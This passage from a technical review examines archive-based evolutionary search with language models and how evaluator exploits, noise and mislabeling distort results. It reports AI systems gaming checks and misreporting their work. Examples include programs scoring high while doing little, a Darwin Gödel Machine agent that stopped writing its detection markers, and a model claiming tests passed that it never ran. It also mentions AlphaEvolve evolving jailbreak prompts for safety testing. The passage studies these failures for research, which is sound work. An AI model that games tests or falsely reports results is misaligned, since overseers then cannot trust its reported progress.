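The model's most serious omission is descent. It draws 10,000 independent candidates and selects once, while an evolutionary search selects repeatedly and builds on what it selected. In the runs that Oved and colleagues analyzed, each method produced 8,000 programs per task by growing 40 separate seeds for 200 iterations. The 40 starts are independent, but programs grown from the same seed are related and may share a flaw.

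Selection pressure also builds up over repeated rounds. Beirami and colleagues prove a bound for text that a model writes in blocks, with the best of n versions kept at each block. The bounds for the blocks add up, so the divergence after k rounds is at most k × (log n − (n − 1)/n). A line of descent in which each generation keeps the best of n mutations has the same structure. Three generations of best-of-100 use 300 candidates and have a bound of about 10.8. A single round would need about 140,000 independent draws to have the same bound.

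This is an upper limit, and a search may stay well below it. But the figure of 3.6 for a cell of 100 understates selection on the score in an evolved archive. An elite's ancestors have usually won places in other cells, and each of those wins favored whatever raised the score. Picking parents at random removes one source of selection pressure, but every parent in MAP-Elites has already outscored its rivals in a cell.

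The model's errors are also unusually well behaved: very large errors are rare, and errors are unrelated to value except through families that are all equally good on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* finds that the relation between the goal and the error can determine whether a Goodhart effect appears. Suppose a language model acting as judge gives low ratings to unfamiliar ideas, and the best ideas tend to be unfamiliar. The error would then tend to be most negative where value is highest. A shortlist would lose the best ideas first, and an archive would keep them only if unfamiliar ideas had their own cells and didn't have to compete with conventional ones.

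Finally, the comparison gives the archive and the shortlist the same pool of candidates. In a real search, the archive also affects which candidates exist, because it supplies their parents. Roughly a third of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement came from being able to build on agents other than its top scorer. The shortlist's lead of 0.04 in the model is negligible compared with an effect like that. But an archive that helps a search find better legitimate candidates can also help it find exploits, and the model doesn't show which it would find first.

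## Exploits found inside archive-based research systems

The October 2026 audit by Oved and colleagues is the most thorough check of what an archive-based search produces. They examined the logs of 600 finished searches to see whether the leading programs had done their tasks. Three of the five evaluators had given high scores to programs that skipped most of the work. Smaller reports on AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine describe similar exploits, and a few also record what happened to the legitimate candidates in the archive.

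### An audit of 600 searches

Three of the audit's tasks were the engineering problems mentioned earlier: scheduling database transactions, planning data transfers and serving language-model requests. The other two were mathematical problems. One was to find the best way to pack circles into a square. The other, the Heilbronn problem, was to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

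Oved and colleagues ran three search methods on every task: OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search during a run. All three keep an archive and show the language model part of it. On each task, each method had 40 separate runs of 200 rounds, with GPT-5 mini writing the programs.

The researchers went through each search's programs in order, keeping track of the best score that had survived a check. They reran a program only if it would beat that score. This came to about six programs per search instead of 200. For request serving, the logs already recorded the share of requests each program had answered. The researchers applied the same checks to independent samples.

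The table counts the runs whose highest-scoring program failed. The last column gives the ratio of the search's result to that of independent sampling with the same number of tokens, before and after the researchers removed the exploits.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected | Search ÷ independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | 5.06 → 1.02 (AdaEvolve) |
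| Data transfer | no data delivered | 2 of 113 | changed by less than 0.1% |
| Data transfer | a false price | 2 of 113 | 1.08 → 1.05 (EvoX) |
| Request serving | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | exploits excluded beforehand |
| Circle packing | nothing wrong | 0 of 120 | unchanged |
| Heilbronn problem | nothing wrong | 0 of 120 | unchanged |

The scheduling exploit was rare, but it made AdaEvolve seem far ahead of the other methods. The program that placed 3 transactions scored 21,277, while the best complete schedules scored about 4,400. Removing the exploits cut AdaEvolve's ratio from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners had placed every transaction.

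If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit, as they did here, a set of 40 runs has a 64% chance of containing at least one.

In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had that exploit's score. In all three affected runs, the upper part of the archive contained only programs using this exploit. Oved and colleagues had no legitimate program there to use instead, so they dropped those runs from the comparison.

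The data-transfer evaluator had a subtler fault. It calculated a plan's price from network data that the program submitted, not from the network in the task. A program could therefore deliver all the data but understate the route's cost. Rerunning such a program gives the same false price, so the researchers caught these cases only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. One of these programs was EvoX's top scorer. Here the researchers could replace it with a valid program that was nearly as good, and the ratio dropped only from 1.08 to 1.05.

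Exploits were most common in request serving, where in 18% of runs the top-scoring program answered only about 2% of requests. Under all three methods, a researcher who kept the top scorer without requiring a minimum success rate would have chosen one of these programs.

None of the 240 runs on the mathematical tasks ended in an exploit. The evaluators for these tasks check the constructions themselves. The Heilbronn evaluator, for example, rejects any result with a point outside the triangle. The same three methods produced exploits on the engineering tasks, so the difference probably comes from the evaluators rather than the archives.

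The language model also seems to matter. When Oved and colleagues repeated the engineering tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning schedules they checked placed every transaction. Three winning data-transfer solutions still reported incorrect prices.

### What mathematicians saw in AlphaEvolve

Mathematics has the most reliable evaluators, but AlphaEvolve's users still ran into exploits there. Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to the system for three months, and they ran more than 2,300 experiments. One of them reported the list with a redefined length. Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". These accounts come from interviews and messages, so they show that exploits were a familiar problem but not how many experiments contained one.

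Georgiev and colleagues met the same problem in their work with AlphaEvolve and name two sources. Some evaluators relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models, and others tested a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere.

Suppose a problem calls for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks its value at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all 11 points, so it passes, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. A finer grid only changes which functions pass, since cos(200πx) equals 1 at every hundredth. If functions with negative stretches score better, selection will favor those that are negative only between the grid points.

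The AlphaEvolve team had seen many such patterns during development and wrote them into the prompt of a critique agent, a language model that reviews an experiment's setup before the search begins. Bäuerle and colleagues found the agent effective at catching common exploits at that stage, but new ones still often appeared during the search. The agent works from patterns the team already knows, and it reviews the evaluator before the search has produced any programs that might expose the evaluator's faults.

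After that, users have to notice exploits themselves. A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so participants judged progress mostly from score charts and pictures of the constructions. They often launched a trial run, watched it develop, and restarted with a modified setup. Some added a second measure, such as the best score among programs with no violations. One participant said it "takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

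### AlphaEvolve in safety research

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that disguise harmful requests, to test a model's safeguards. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes made the prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so these prompts scored highly. The researchers reduced the problem by changing the metric to count a missing response as a failure. They found surprising failures of this kind common.

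The other task was to design probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The team started from a standard design and let AlphaEvolve produce about 2,500 alternatives. The search scored them on validation data that was separate from the training data and the final test data.

On the test data, the weighted error fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the best evolved one. The team estimated that this closed about half of the gap to the best possible probe. But the gain was smaller than the validation scores had suggested, and one of the team's own designs did about as well, at 2.50%. Kramár and colleagues think part of the apparent progress was luck, because a probe's quality depends partly on its random starting values. To reduce this effect, they had the evaluator train each design several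 times.

The improvement was also uneven. The starting design missed 87.88% of attacks placed inside very long inputs, while the evolved probe missed only 4.76%. On known jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past safeguards, the evolved probe missed 11.28% and the starting design missed 2.40%. A probe from earlier in the same search missed 42.28% of them. The search's score left out jailbreaks, so getting worse at them did not lower a design's score. The score therefore stopped matching what the researchers wanted, even though no program had exploited a fault in the evaluator. They recommend tracking additional measures that the search does not optimize.

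### Cache policies that kept everything

The work on cache policies shows more directly what an exploit can do to an archive. A language model stores data about each token it has read in a KV cache, which for long texts can take up as much memory as the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* used OpenEvolve to look for rules that discard most of the cache but still let the model answer questions about the text.

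An early run with three islands and a population of 200 stalled at a mediocre score. To add variety, the researchers did four more runs with 9 or 12 islands and populations of 400 or 600, and in three of these they also made the language model's output more random. None of the four found the better type of policy they were looking for.

Two of the four runs reported a score of 95.6, while the model scores 95.7 with its whole cache. Their policies were supposed to discard 88% of the entries but discarded nothing. The original code sorted the entries so that the best ones came last, then cut the list down to those. The language model had removed the cut, which was a few characters long, in an edit. So the function returned every entry, and the evaluator didn't check how many it received.

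With the cut restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best existing method scored 70.6, and the project's final policy scored 84.6. The exploit had made the two policies look equally excellent, although the first was only close to the best existing method and the second was far worse.

The researchers later ran a longer search of 1,500 rounds. By round 1,073, its best program combined the same three signals as the project's final policy and scored 90.7, within about half a point of that policy's score on the same test. By round 1,264, a new best program scored 95.6. This program also lacked the cut, although the researchers had marked that part of the code as off limits. OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention the markers, and its editing step didn't enforce them.

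The archive had not kept the good program from round 1,073, and the researchers had to go back to that point in the run for the result they reported. The good program and the exploit came from different lineages, so the good one had not turned into the exploit through a bad edit. OpenEvolve can drop a program when a higher scorer takes its cell or when the population reaches its limit, and an inflated score could help an exploit in either case. This is a clear example of an archive losing the kind of candidate that would have made it useful, but it is only one run, since two companion runs stalled before saving any results.

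The researchers then made the evaluator reject any policy that returned the wrong number of entries, instead of giving it a low score. Rejection keeps the policy out of the archive, where even a low-scoring program can fill an empty cell and become a parent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's gamed objective

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive did keep a legitimate alternative. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe using the system to reduce a fault in its language model. The model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without running the tool, when its input became very long. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

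To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code wrote special markers into its records whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent worked on three coding tasks and could score up to 2 points on each. It earned one point for avoiding imitation and, only if it earned that point, a second for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

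Two agents stood out during the 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, including one that deleted reports of tool calls that never happened. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent. Its code no longer wrote the markers, although the instructions said not to change them. The model had no markers to imitate, so the check found nothing wrong, even though the model could still invent tool calls.

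Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were not hidden. Hiding them was not enough in this case because the agents could edit the code that contained the markers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working agent, so agent 114 could not displace agent 96, an advantage over the archive in the cache project. But keeping both agents did not show which one was legitimate. A rule that returned the top scorer would have chosen agent 114, and the researchers had to look at what it had changed to see that it hadn't solved the problem.

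The archive may also have made this exploit easier to reach. If the agents are numbered in order of creation, agent 96 was already the top scorer when agent 114 appeared. A search that always built on its top scorer would have been modifying agent 96 by then, and might have found a different exploit. This one came from modifying an agent one step from the start, which the archive allowed.

### How an exploit spreads

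An exploit enters an archive like any other high scorer, by winning a cell, and is then very hard to remove. Suppose the program that scored 21,277 in the scheduling audit held a cell in a MAP-Elites archive. A new program that scheduled all 300 transactions and scored 4,500 would be the best legitimate program so far, but it would not replace the exploit, and neither would later legitimate programs.

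The exploit can then become a parent, and descendants that inherit it can win other cells. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* warns that a single exploit can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search meaningless. The paper's system therefore bars programs it flags as exploits from becoming parents.

Exploits can also spread through the example programs that OpenEvolve includes in the prompt alongside the parent, because the language model can copy an exploit from an example into the child of a legitimate program. Barring exploits from becoming parents would not prevent this if they could still appear as examples.

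Migration favors high scorers, so it is likely to take exploits to other islands. Islands can contain the damage only until the next migration.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues that selection can also remove safeguards. They often take time or reduce performance, so a version without them may score higher and have more descendants. The paper does not measure this effect, but its argument suggests that a search could lose a program's own error checks even if no exploit had appeared.

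*AI Finds A Way* describes a safety-testing system whose MAP-Elites archive filled with misjudged candidates. Switching to a judge that compared candidates helped.

### The missing comparison

These cases show that exploits also occur in archive-based search. They leave open whether exploits are less common there than in a search that always builds on its top scorer, because none of the studies ran both kinds of search under the same conditions and counted the exploits. A search of preprints found no experiment that did.

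The audit by Oved and colleagues comes closest to comparing search with and without an archive, but all three of its search methods use archives. Independent sampling has no archive, and an exploit found that way has no descendants, but the audit doesn't report how many of the independent samples were exploits. EvoX had no scheduling exploits, but this is weak evidence that its way of choosing programs is safer, because if the three affected runs had fallen at random among the 120, there would be about a 29% chance that none were EvoX runs. EvoX's top data-transfer result also had a false price.

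*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* compares search components at equal budgets, but Oved and colleagues point out that it includes no audit of the programs. In the cache project, the exploit appeared in two of the four runs with added variety and not in the earlier run with three islands. But the researchers changed several settings at once, and five runs are too few to separate the effect of the islands from chance.

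An archive may either limit exploits or encourage them. Choosing parents at random should slow an exploit's spread, and never deleting a working candidate will keep legitimate alternatives. But an archive also rewards finding unusual candidates, which evaluators may judge less reliably.

*AI Finds A Way* describes a walking robot whose archive sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that values near zero for both feet were impossible. To see what would happen, they removed a rule that ended a trial when the robot fell, and were pleasantly surprised when the search found robots that glided along on their hips with their feet hardly touching the ground. In a research system, a search could fill the unusual cells of its archive with candidates that work only because the evaluator wasn't designed for such cases.

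A fair test would give both kinds of search the same tasks, language model, evaluator and number of tokens, then check the results with a method neither search had used. It should count how often each search ends in an exploit and how often a good legitimate candidate remains at the end. Oved and colleagues suggest recording how much of the task each candidate completed as a single number, so that programs would not need to be rerun.

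Such a test would need many runs. In the scheduling task, 2.5% of runs ended in an exploit. It would take about 900 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting twice that rate in another method, at the 5% significance level. Request serving would be more practical because exploits were much more common there. Detecting a fall from 18% to 9% would take about 220 runs per method, compared with the audit's 40.

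## Lucky entries and false diversity in an archive

An exploit enters an archive because its score is inflated. Archives also depend on a second measurement, the descriptor, which determines a candidate's cell and therefore which candidates it competes with. If the descriptor is wrong, a poor candidate can get in without an inflated score, because any candidate can fill an empty cell. Descriptors can be wrong by chance, and the search can also exploit flaws in how they are measured, as it can with scores. Either way, the archive looks more varied than it is.

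### How luck fills the cells

MAP-Elites evaluates each candidate only once. Suppose a benchmark score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that 100 equally good candidates compete for one cell. The cell keeps the one with the luckiest run, so its recorded score is about 12.5 points too high on average. After 10,000 such candidates, it is about 19 points too high.

If a new candidate really is 10 points better than the others, its single evaluation beats the recorded score about 30% of the time after 100 candidates, but only about 3% of the time after 10,000. A real improvement therefore becomes less likely to displace a lucky elite as the search runs longer, and the lucky elite continues to produce offspring.

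In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the best controller in a MAP-Elites archive for a simulated one-legged robot had a recorded score of 2,648.31. When the researchers replayed it, the robot hopped forward a few steps and fell over. The controller's only evaluation had probably been a lucky one.

Luck affects descriptors too. Suppose the descriptor has two features, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error. The chance that one evaluation puts a candidate in the right cell depends on how wide the cells are compared with the typical error:

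| Cell width ÷ standard deviation of the error | Chance of landing in the right cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 85% |

Dividing the grid more finely to get a more detailed archive therefore misplaces more candidates. Whether this happens in a research system depends on the descriptor. Code length is exact, so it causes no such errors, but running time varies with the machine's workload, and a language model may label the same program differently when asked twice.

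Misplacement also favors unstable candidates. A candidate whose behavior changes between evaluations can win several cells because its near-copies land in many of them, whereas a candidate that always behaves the same way competes with its near-copies for one cell. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, cite earlier work that found this bias in MAP-Elites. In one of their own tests, with a simulated walking robot, MAP-Elites produced a worse archive than a method that only generated random candidates and kept the best in each cell. They suggest that MAP-Elites keeps evaluating similar candidates until one gets a lucky result.

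### Illusory and corrected archives

When chance has distorted the scores and descriptors in the archive that a search returns, researchers call it an illusory archive. To correct it, they evaluate every elite more times, usually between 50 and about 1,000. They then place each elite in a new, empty grid, called the corrected archive, according to its typical score and descriptor. If two elites belong in the same cell, only the better one stays.

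The QD-score loss measures the difference:

QD-score loss = (QD-score of the illusory archive − QD-score of the corrected archive) / QD-score of the illusory archive

Suppose an archive has four elites with recorded scores of 70, 60, 50 and 40, which gives a QD-score of 220. On re-evaluation, the first is worth only 50. The second is worth 60 as recorded, but it belongs in the third one's cell, where it replaces the third elite. The fourth is as good as recorded. The corrected archive fills three cells instead of four, with elites worth 50, 60 and 40. Its QD-score is 150, a loss of 70/220, or 32%.

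In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added random errors to the scores and descriptors in three tasks: a standard mathematical test function, a simulated robot arm and a simulated six-legged robot. Fewer than 20% of the elites that MAP-Elites kept were in the right cell.

The errors don't have to be artificial. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) studied four simulated robots whose starting positions varied slightly between attempts. On three of the four, MAP-Elites had a larger QD-score loss than every other method except one. Its top score also fell significantly more on re-evaluation than that of PGA-MAP-Elites, a variant that uses reinforcement learning to improve some of the candidates. The top score of PGA-MAP-Elites fell by less than 20% on every robot.

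*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) compared the corrected QD-scores of several methods, each allowed the same number of evaluations. The grid had 1,024 cells, and each could contribute between 0 and 1, so the maximum score was 1,024.

| Method | Robot arm | Four-legged robot | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 506 | 118 | 67 |
| MAP-Elites, averaging 32 evaluations per candidate | 534 | 307 | 169 |
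| ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites archive | 722 | 766 | 81 |

ARIA, which Grillotti and colleagues introduced, repairs an archive after the search has finished. It adjusts each elite to land in its cell more reliably, then uses the repaired elites to fill the empty cells next to them. It did less well on the two-legged robot when it started from a MAP-Elites archive, probably because MAP-Elites had found few good walkers to repair. Starting from a single well-trained walker, ARIA reached 248.

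### What it costs to remove the luck

The simplest remedy is to evaluate each candidate several times and average the scores. Averaging N evaluations divides the typical error by √N, so 32 evaluations make it 5.7 times smaller. But a total of 1,024 evaluations then covers only 32 new candidates instead of 1,024.

Averaging can also discard stepping stones. A robot just learning to walk will sometimes take a few good steps and sometimes fall. One lucky attempt would get it into the archive, where its descendants could become steadier, but its average score may be too low to get it in. In the 2023 tests, Flageat and Cully found that averaging did worse than plain MAP-Elites with a budget of only 256 evaluations per round.

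Adaptive sampling concentrates extra evaluations on elites and strong challengers. A new candidate can replace an elite only if it is still better after the same number of evaluations. The search drops weak challengers early and re-evaluates the elite once after each failed challenge. Suppose an elite averages 70 over six evaluations. A challenger that first scores 80 must still average above 70 after five more evaluations to take the cell, whereas one that first scores 40 can be dropped immediately. Elites that survive many challenges therefore have the most reliable scores.

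Adaptive sampling has to let elites move between cells when new evaluations show that they belong elsewhere. In the 2020 experiments, a version that left them in place did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Its elites had accurate scores, so lucky newcomers could no longer displace them, but some were in the wrong cells and blocked the candidates that belonged there. Adaptive sampling is also slow because each decision depends on earlier ones, which makes it hard to run many evaluations at once.

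Archive-sampling, which Flageat and Cully introduced in 2023, avoids that delay by re-evaluating the whole archive in every round. The number of re-evaluations grows with the archive. An archive with 1,024 cells and two candidates in each needs 2,048 evaluations per round before the search tries anything new.

Deep-Grid, the method from the 2020 paper, avoids repeated evaluations. Each cell holds up to 50 candidates. Every new candidate enters its cell, and if the cell is full, it replaces a random occupant, even one with a higher score. To choose a parent, the search picks a random cell and then a candidate within it, favoring higher scorers. A reliably good candidate tends to have offspring that land in the same cell and also score well, so its descendants gradually take over the cell. A lucky candidate's offspring tend to score badly or land elsewhere, and new candidates eventually replace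 it. About 20% of Deep-Grid's cells were in the wrong place, compared with more than 80% for MAP-Elites.

Deep-Grid relies on candidates in the same cell being similar enough to serve as repeated tests of each other. This condition failed for the walking robots, whose neural networks had about 20,000 parameters, so very different networks could produce the same descriptor. Programs written by a language model probably have the same problem, because two programs of equal length and complexity may use unrelated methods. The score of one would then be weak evidence of how good the other is.

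Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, propose a compromise called Extract-ME, which uses a quarter of its evaluations to re-test candidates already in the archive. If MAP-Elites would test 128 new candidates in a round, Extract-ME tests 96 and uses the other 32 evaluations for re-testing. It takes the re-tested candidates out of their cells, adds the new results to their records and puts them back wherever they now belong. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, so a replacement is ready if the elite moves. Extract-ME matched the best existing method on each test task and beat all of them on the four-legged robot.

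Of these methods, Extract-ME has the most practical evaluation budget for research systems. ARIA uses about 410,000 evaluations for each cell it works on and up to 430 million in total, which is feasible with a fast simulator but would cost up to $4.3 million at one cent per evaluation. Re-checking a fraction of the elites during the search, as Extract-ME does, makes more sense when each evaluation means running a coding agent on a benchmark, where lucky agent designs are also a known problem.

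None of these remedies removes an exploit that gets the same inflated score on every run. Repeating the evaluation would only make its place in the archive look better supported.

### A generator that labeled its own puzzles

A search can also exploit errors in the descriptor, especially if a language model assigns it. A clear example comes from ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles, which Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*. Each puzzle is a short program that checks whether an answer is correct. The aim is a collection of hard puzzles that together require many different combinations of skills.

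ACES scores each puzzle by its difficulty. A language model attempts the puzzle 50 times, and the score is the percentage of attempts that fail. ACES discards puzzles that the model never solves, since they may be impossible.

The descriptor is the set of programming skills a puzzle requires, from a list of 20 that includes recursion and hashing. A second language model, the labeler, assigns the skills. There are 21,700 cells, which is the number of ways to choose up to five skills from 20. One round works like this:

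1. Pick a target cell at random, such as recursion plus hashing.
2. Take one puzzle from each of the three nearest filled cells, favoring harder ones.
3. Show these to a language model, the generator, and ask it for new puzzles that need the target skills.
4. Measure the difficulty of each new puzzle.
5. Have the labeler list the skills it requires, and store it in the matching cell.

In early experiments, the generator often wrote simple, generic puzzles whose descriptions listed the requested skills, although solving the puzzles didn't require those skills. The labeler copied the skills from the descriptions, so the puzzles went into cells for rare combinations and the search used them as examples too often. The generator then wrote more puzzles with misleading descriptions. Pourcel and colleagues call this label hacking.

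*AI Finds A Way* gives a more dramatic account of the same project. In a test that started with only three puzzles in the archive, the generator put a comment listing complex skills above simple, unrelated code. The labeler repeated the list, and most of the cells filled up. Judged by coverage alone, the search would have seemed to be going extremely well.

The fix was to hide the generator's account of its own work from the labeler. In the published version of ACES, a separate step describes each puzzle without mentioning the target skills, and the labeler sees this description along with the puzzle and its solution. *AI Finds A Way* describes a stricter version, in which the labeler sees only the code. Pourcel and colleagues present their fix as a way to reduce label hacking, and warn that any rating or label from a language model is vulnerable to it. The code itself could still mislead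 a labeler, for example if a function's name mentions a skill it doesn't use.

Gaming a descriptor is easier than gaming a score in one respect. The scheduling exploit had to outscore legitimate programs, but ACES keeps several puzzles in a cell, so a mislabeled one gets in without outscoring any. The damage is also easier to limit, because ACES favors the harder puzzles in a cell when it picks examples. It would choose a hard puzzle that really needs the cell's skills far more often than a simple, mislabeled one. But the search is less likely to produce a hard, correctly labeled puzzle while misleading ones keep serving as examples, and the mislabeled puzzle stays in its cell either way.

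Pourcel and colleagues also measured diversity with a metric the search had not used, the average distance between puzzle embeddings. If an archive fills thousands of cells but this distance stays small, the descriptor's labels probably exaggerate the archive's variety.

### When a model decides what is new

OMNI relied on a language model to recognize trivial variations, but ACES shows that such a model's judgment can depend on the description included in a candidate. Research hypotheses are especially vulnerable to this because they consist entirely of text, with no code for the model to examine.

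*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) describes a system that faces this problem. The system recommends items from a fixed list, such as companies to acquire or papers to read, and writes a reason for each. Since an item can be a good choice for many reasons, the search covers pairs of items and reasons. In each round, the system picks an item, favoring those that look promising and those unlike anything in the archive. A language model then writes a reason, using three random archive entries as examples.

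To decide whether to keep the new pair, the system uses embeddings to find the three most similar entries in the archive, and a second model judges whether the pair is novel compared with them. If it is, the pair enters the archive immediately. Otherwise it must beat its nearest neighbor in a direct comparison that hides from the judge which of the two is new.

A verdict of "new" therefore lets a proposal skip the quality comparison. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proposals repeat existing ideas and the judge mistakes 5% of these for new ones. Then 45 repeats enter the archive regardless of quality. Each can also serve as an example for later proposals, so wording that tends to be judged new can spread.

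In an archive of 300 entries, the judge also compares a new candidate with only three. If an old idea returns in different words, or attached to a very different company, the embedding may place it far from the original, and the judge would then never compare the two.

Ishida and colleagues chose a judge from a different developer's model family than the models that wrote the reasons, to keep a model from favoring its own style. For children's books, the quality score was a real reader's rating of the book, which no wording could change, but the decision about novelty still depended on the language model.

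### Many entries, few ideas

An archive can also have accurate scores and labels but little real variety. In QD-Rec's experiments, the archive kept growing through 1,000 evaluations, but its diversity barely changed after about the first 100. Part of the growth came from the system choosing different items. No final archive contained the same item twice, so each entry was about a different company, customer, paper or book, but fifty entries could still recommend fifty companies for much the same reason.

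A flat curve doesn't settle how many ideas there are, because average distance is a poor way to count them. Suppose two entries differ by 0 if they share an idea and by 1 if they don't, and that every idea has the same number of entries. Picking two entries at random, with the same one allowed twice, gives these averages:

| Entries | Ideas | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 |
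| 1,000 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

Going from ten ideas to a thousand barely changes the average difference. A more useful number is 1 / (1 − average difference), which gives 10, 10, 100 and 1,000 here. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the effective number of species in a habitat. With real embeddings the result is approximate, because two statements of the same idea never have exactly the same embedding.

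Program archives are prone to the same problem, since versions of one method can fill many cells that differ only in code length. Each new version may score slightly higher, so coverage and the best score can both keep rising after the search has stopped finding new methods. The search is then at a local optimum in its choice of method. Changes to the details still help, but larger gains would take a different idea, and the first program that tries one will probably score worse than the polished versions of the old method.

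Adding places to the archive helps only if the language model generates different entries to fill them. In the cache project, for example, the four runs with more islands and larger populations never found the better type of policy.

One remedy is to use models from different families to write the candidates, since each model proposes some ideas often and others almost never. Suppose one model would suggest a certain method once in 10,000 attempts and another would suggest it once in 100. With 1,000 attempts from the first model, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing the method. Splitting the attempts equally between the two models raises this to more than 99%. The mixture is useful when a researcher doesn't know which model is more likely to propose the missing idea. Georgiev and colleagues had the impression that cheaper models sometimes improved AlphaEvolve's results, which fits this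 explanation, although they didn't isolate the cause. The benefit is smaller when the models have learned from much of the same text and tend to miss the same ideas.

The archive also has to keep a new idea after a model proposes it. In a grid based on code length, the first rough version of a new method competes with the best version of the old method at that length, and usually loses. A descriptor that records the type of method would give the new idea its own cell, but a language model would probably have to assign the type. A program that uses an old method could then get its own cell because a comment calls the method new, so the labeling model should see the code without its comments.

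## Choosing from an archive with a second check

A researcher still has to choose among the many different ideas in an archive, and their variety protects against a faulty score only if the choice is based on a second check that played no part in the search. That check could be a test on new data, a physical experiment, a proof checker, an expert or another AI agent. These differ in how many candidates they can handle and which faults they catch.

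### Testing on new data

The simplest second check repeats the original measurement on data the search never used. *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) did this for programs that rank hotels on a travel website. A language model rewrote the programs, and the search scored them on a small set of past customer queries. Patel and Patel then scored the winners on about 60,000 other queries.

In their first experiment, the model could change only the formula that the ranker learns from. Scores rose steadily during the search, but on the new queries the best program beat its starting version by only 0.0002, which could easily be chance. Random changes with the same budget did at least as well. Most single changes improved the score by less than 0.005, while the search's scores had a margin of error of 0.007 to 0.009, so the search was mostly picking lucky programs. Scoring each program on 6,000 queries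 instead of 1,600 halved the margin of error and tripled the gain on the new queries.

In the second experiment, the model could change the whole program, and these changes had larger effects. The best run gained 0.0180 on the queries used in the search and 0.0130 on the new ones, so about 70% of the gain carried over. All three runs beat a carefully tuned conventional ranker.

A test on new data can expose a score that came from luck, but not a fault in the measurement itself, such as the one Oved and colleagues found in the data-transfer evaluator. The programs must also have no access to the new data. *AI Finds A Way* reports that one FunSearch program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

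### Experiments, proofs and experts

A different kind of measurement can catch faults that more data of the same kind can't, but it may take far longer. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how long several measurements take. Checking a new procedure for multiplying matrices takes less than a millisecond, so a search can check every candidate exactly. Simulating one design for controlling traffic on a large computer network takes 11 to 27 hours. Testing one way of charging a battery on real cells takes about four days, so 10,000 tests in a row would take about 110 years.

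Even a physical experiment tests only what it measures. *AI Finds A Way* describes a controller, trained by trial and error, that kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, so the physicists asked the team not to use the controller again, and the team retrained it without those coils.

A proof checker needs a formal statement of the claim and a proof of it. It would reject the function that is negative only between an evaluator's grid points, because there is no valid proof that the function is never negative. But it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the researcher meant.

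Experts can judge results that no one has written a test for, but one surprising candidate can take them days, so they can't review hundreds. Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for quantum-optics experiments, and it returned one for a ten-dimensional entangled state when Krenn had thought nine was the limit. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn concluded that the result was real and that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s.

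### An agent that reads the code

A language model can read code much faster than a person can, and Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, uses one to check programs during the search. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags as exploits can't become parents.

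The test task was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Each setting had two runs of 40 million tokens. In some, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best valid score, filter on | Best valid score, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
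| GPT-5.2 Codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

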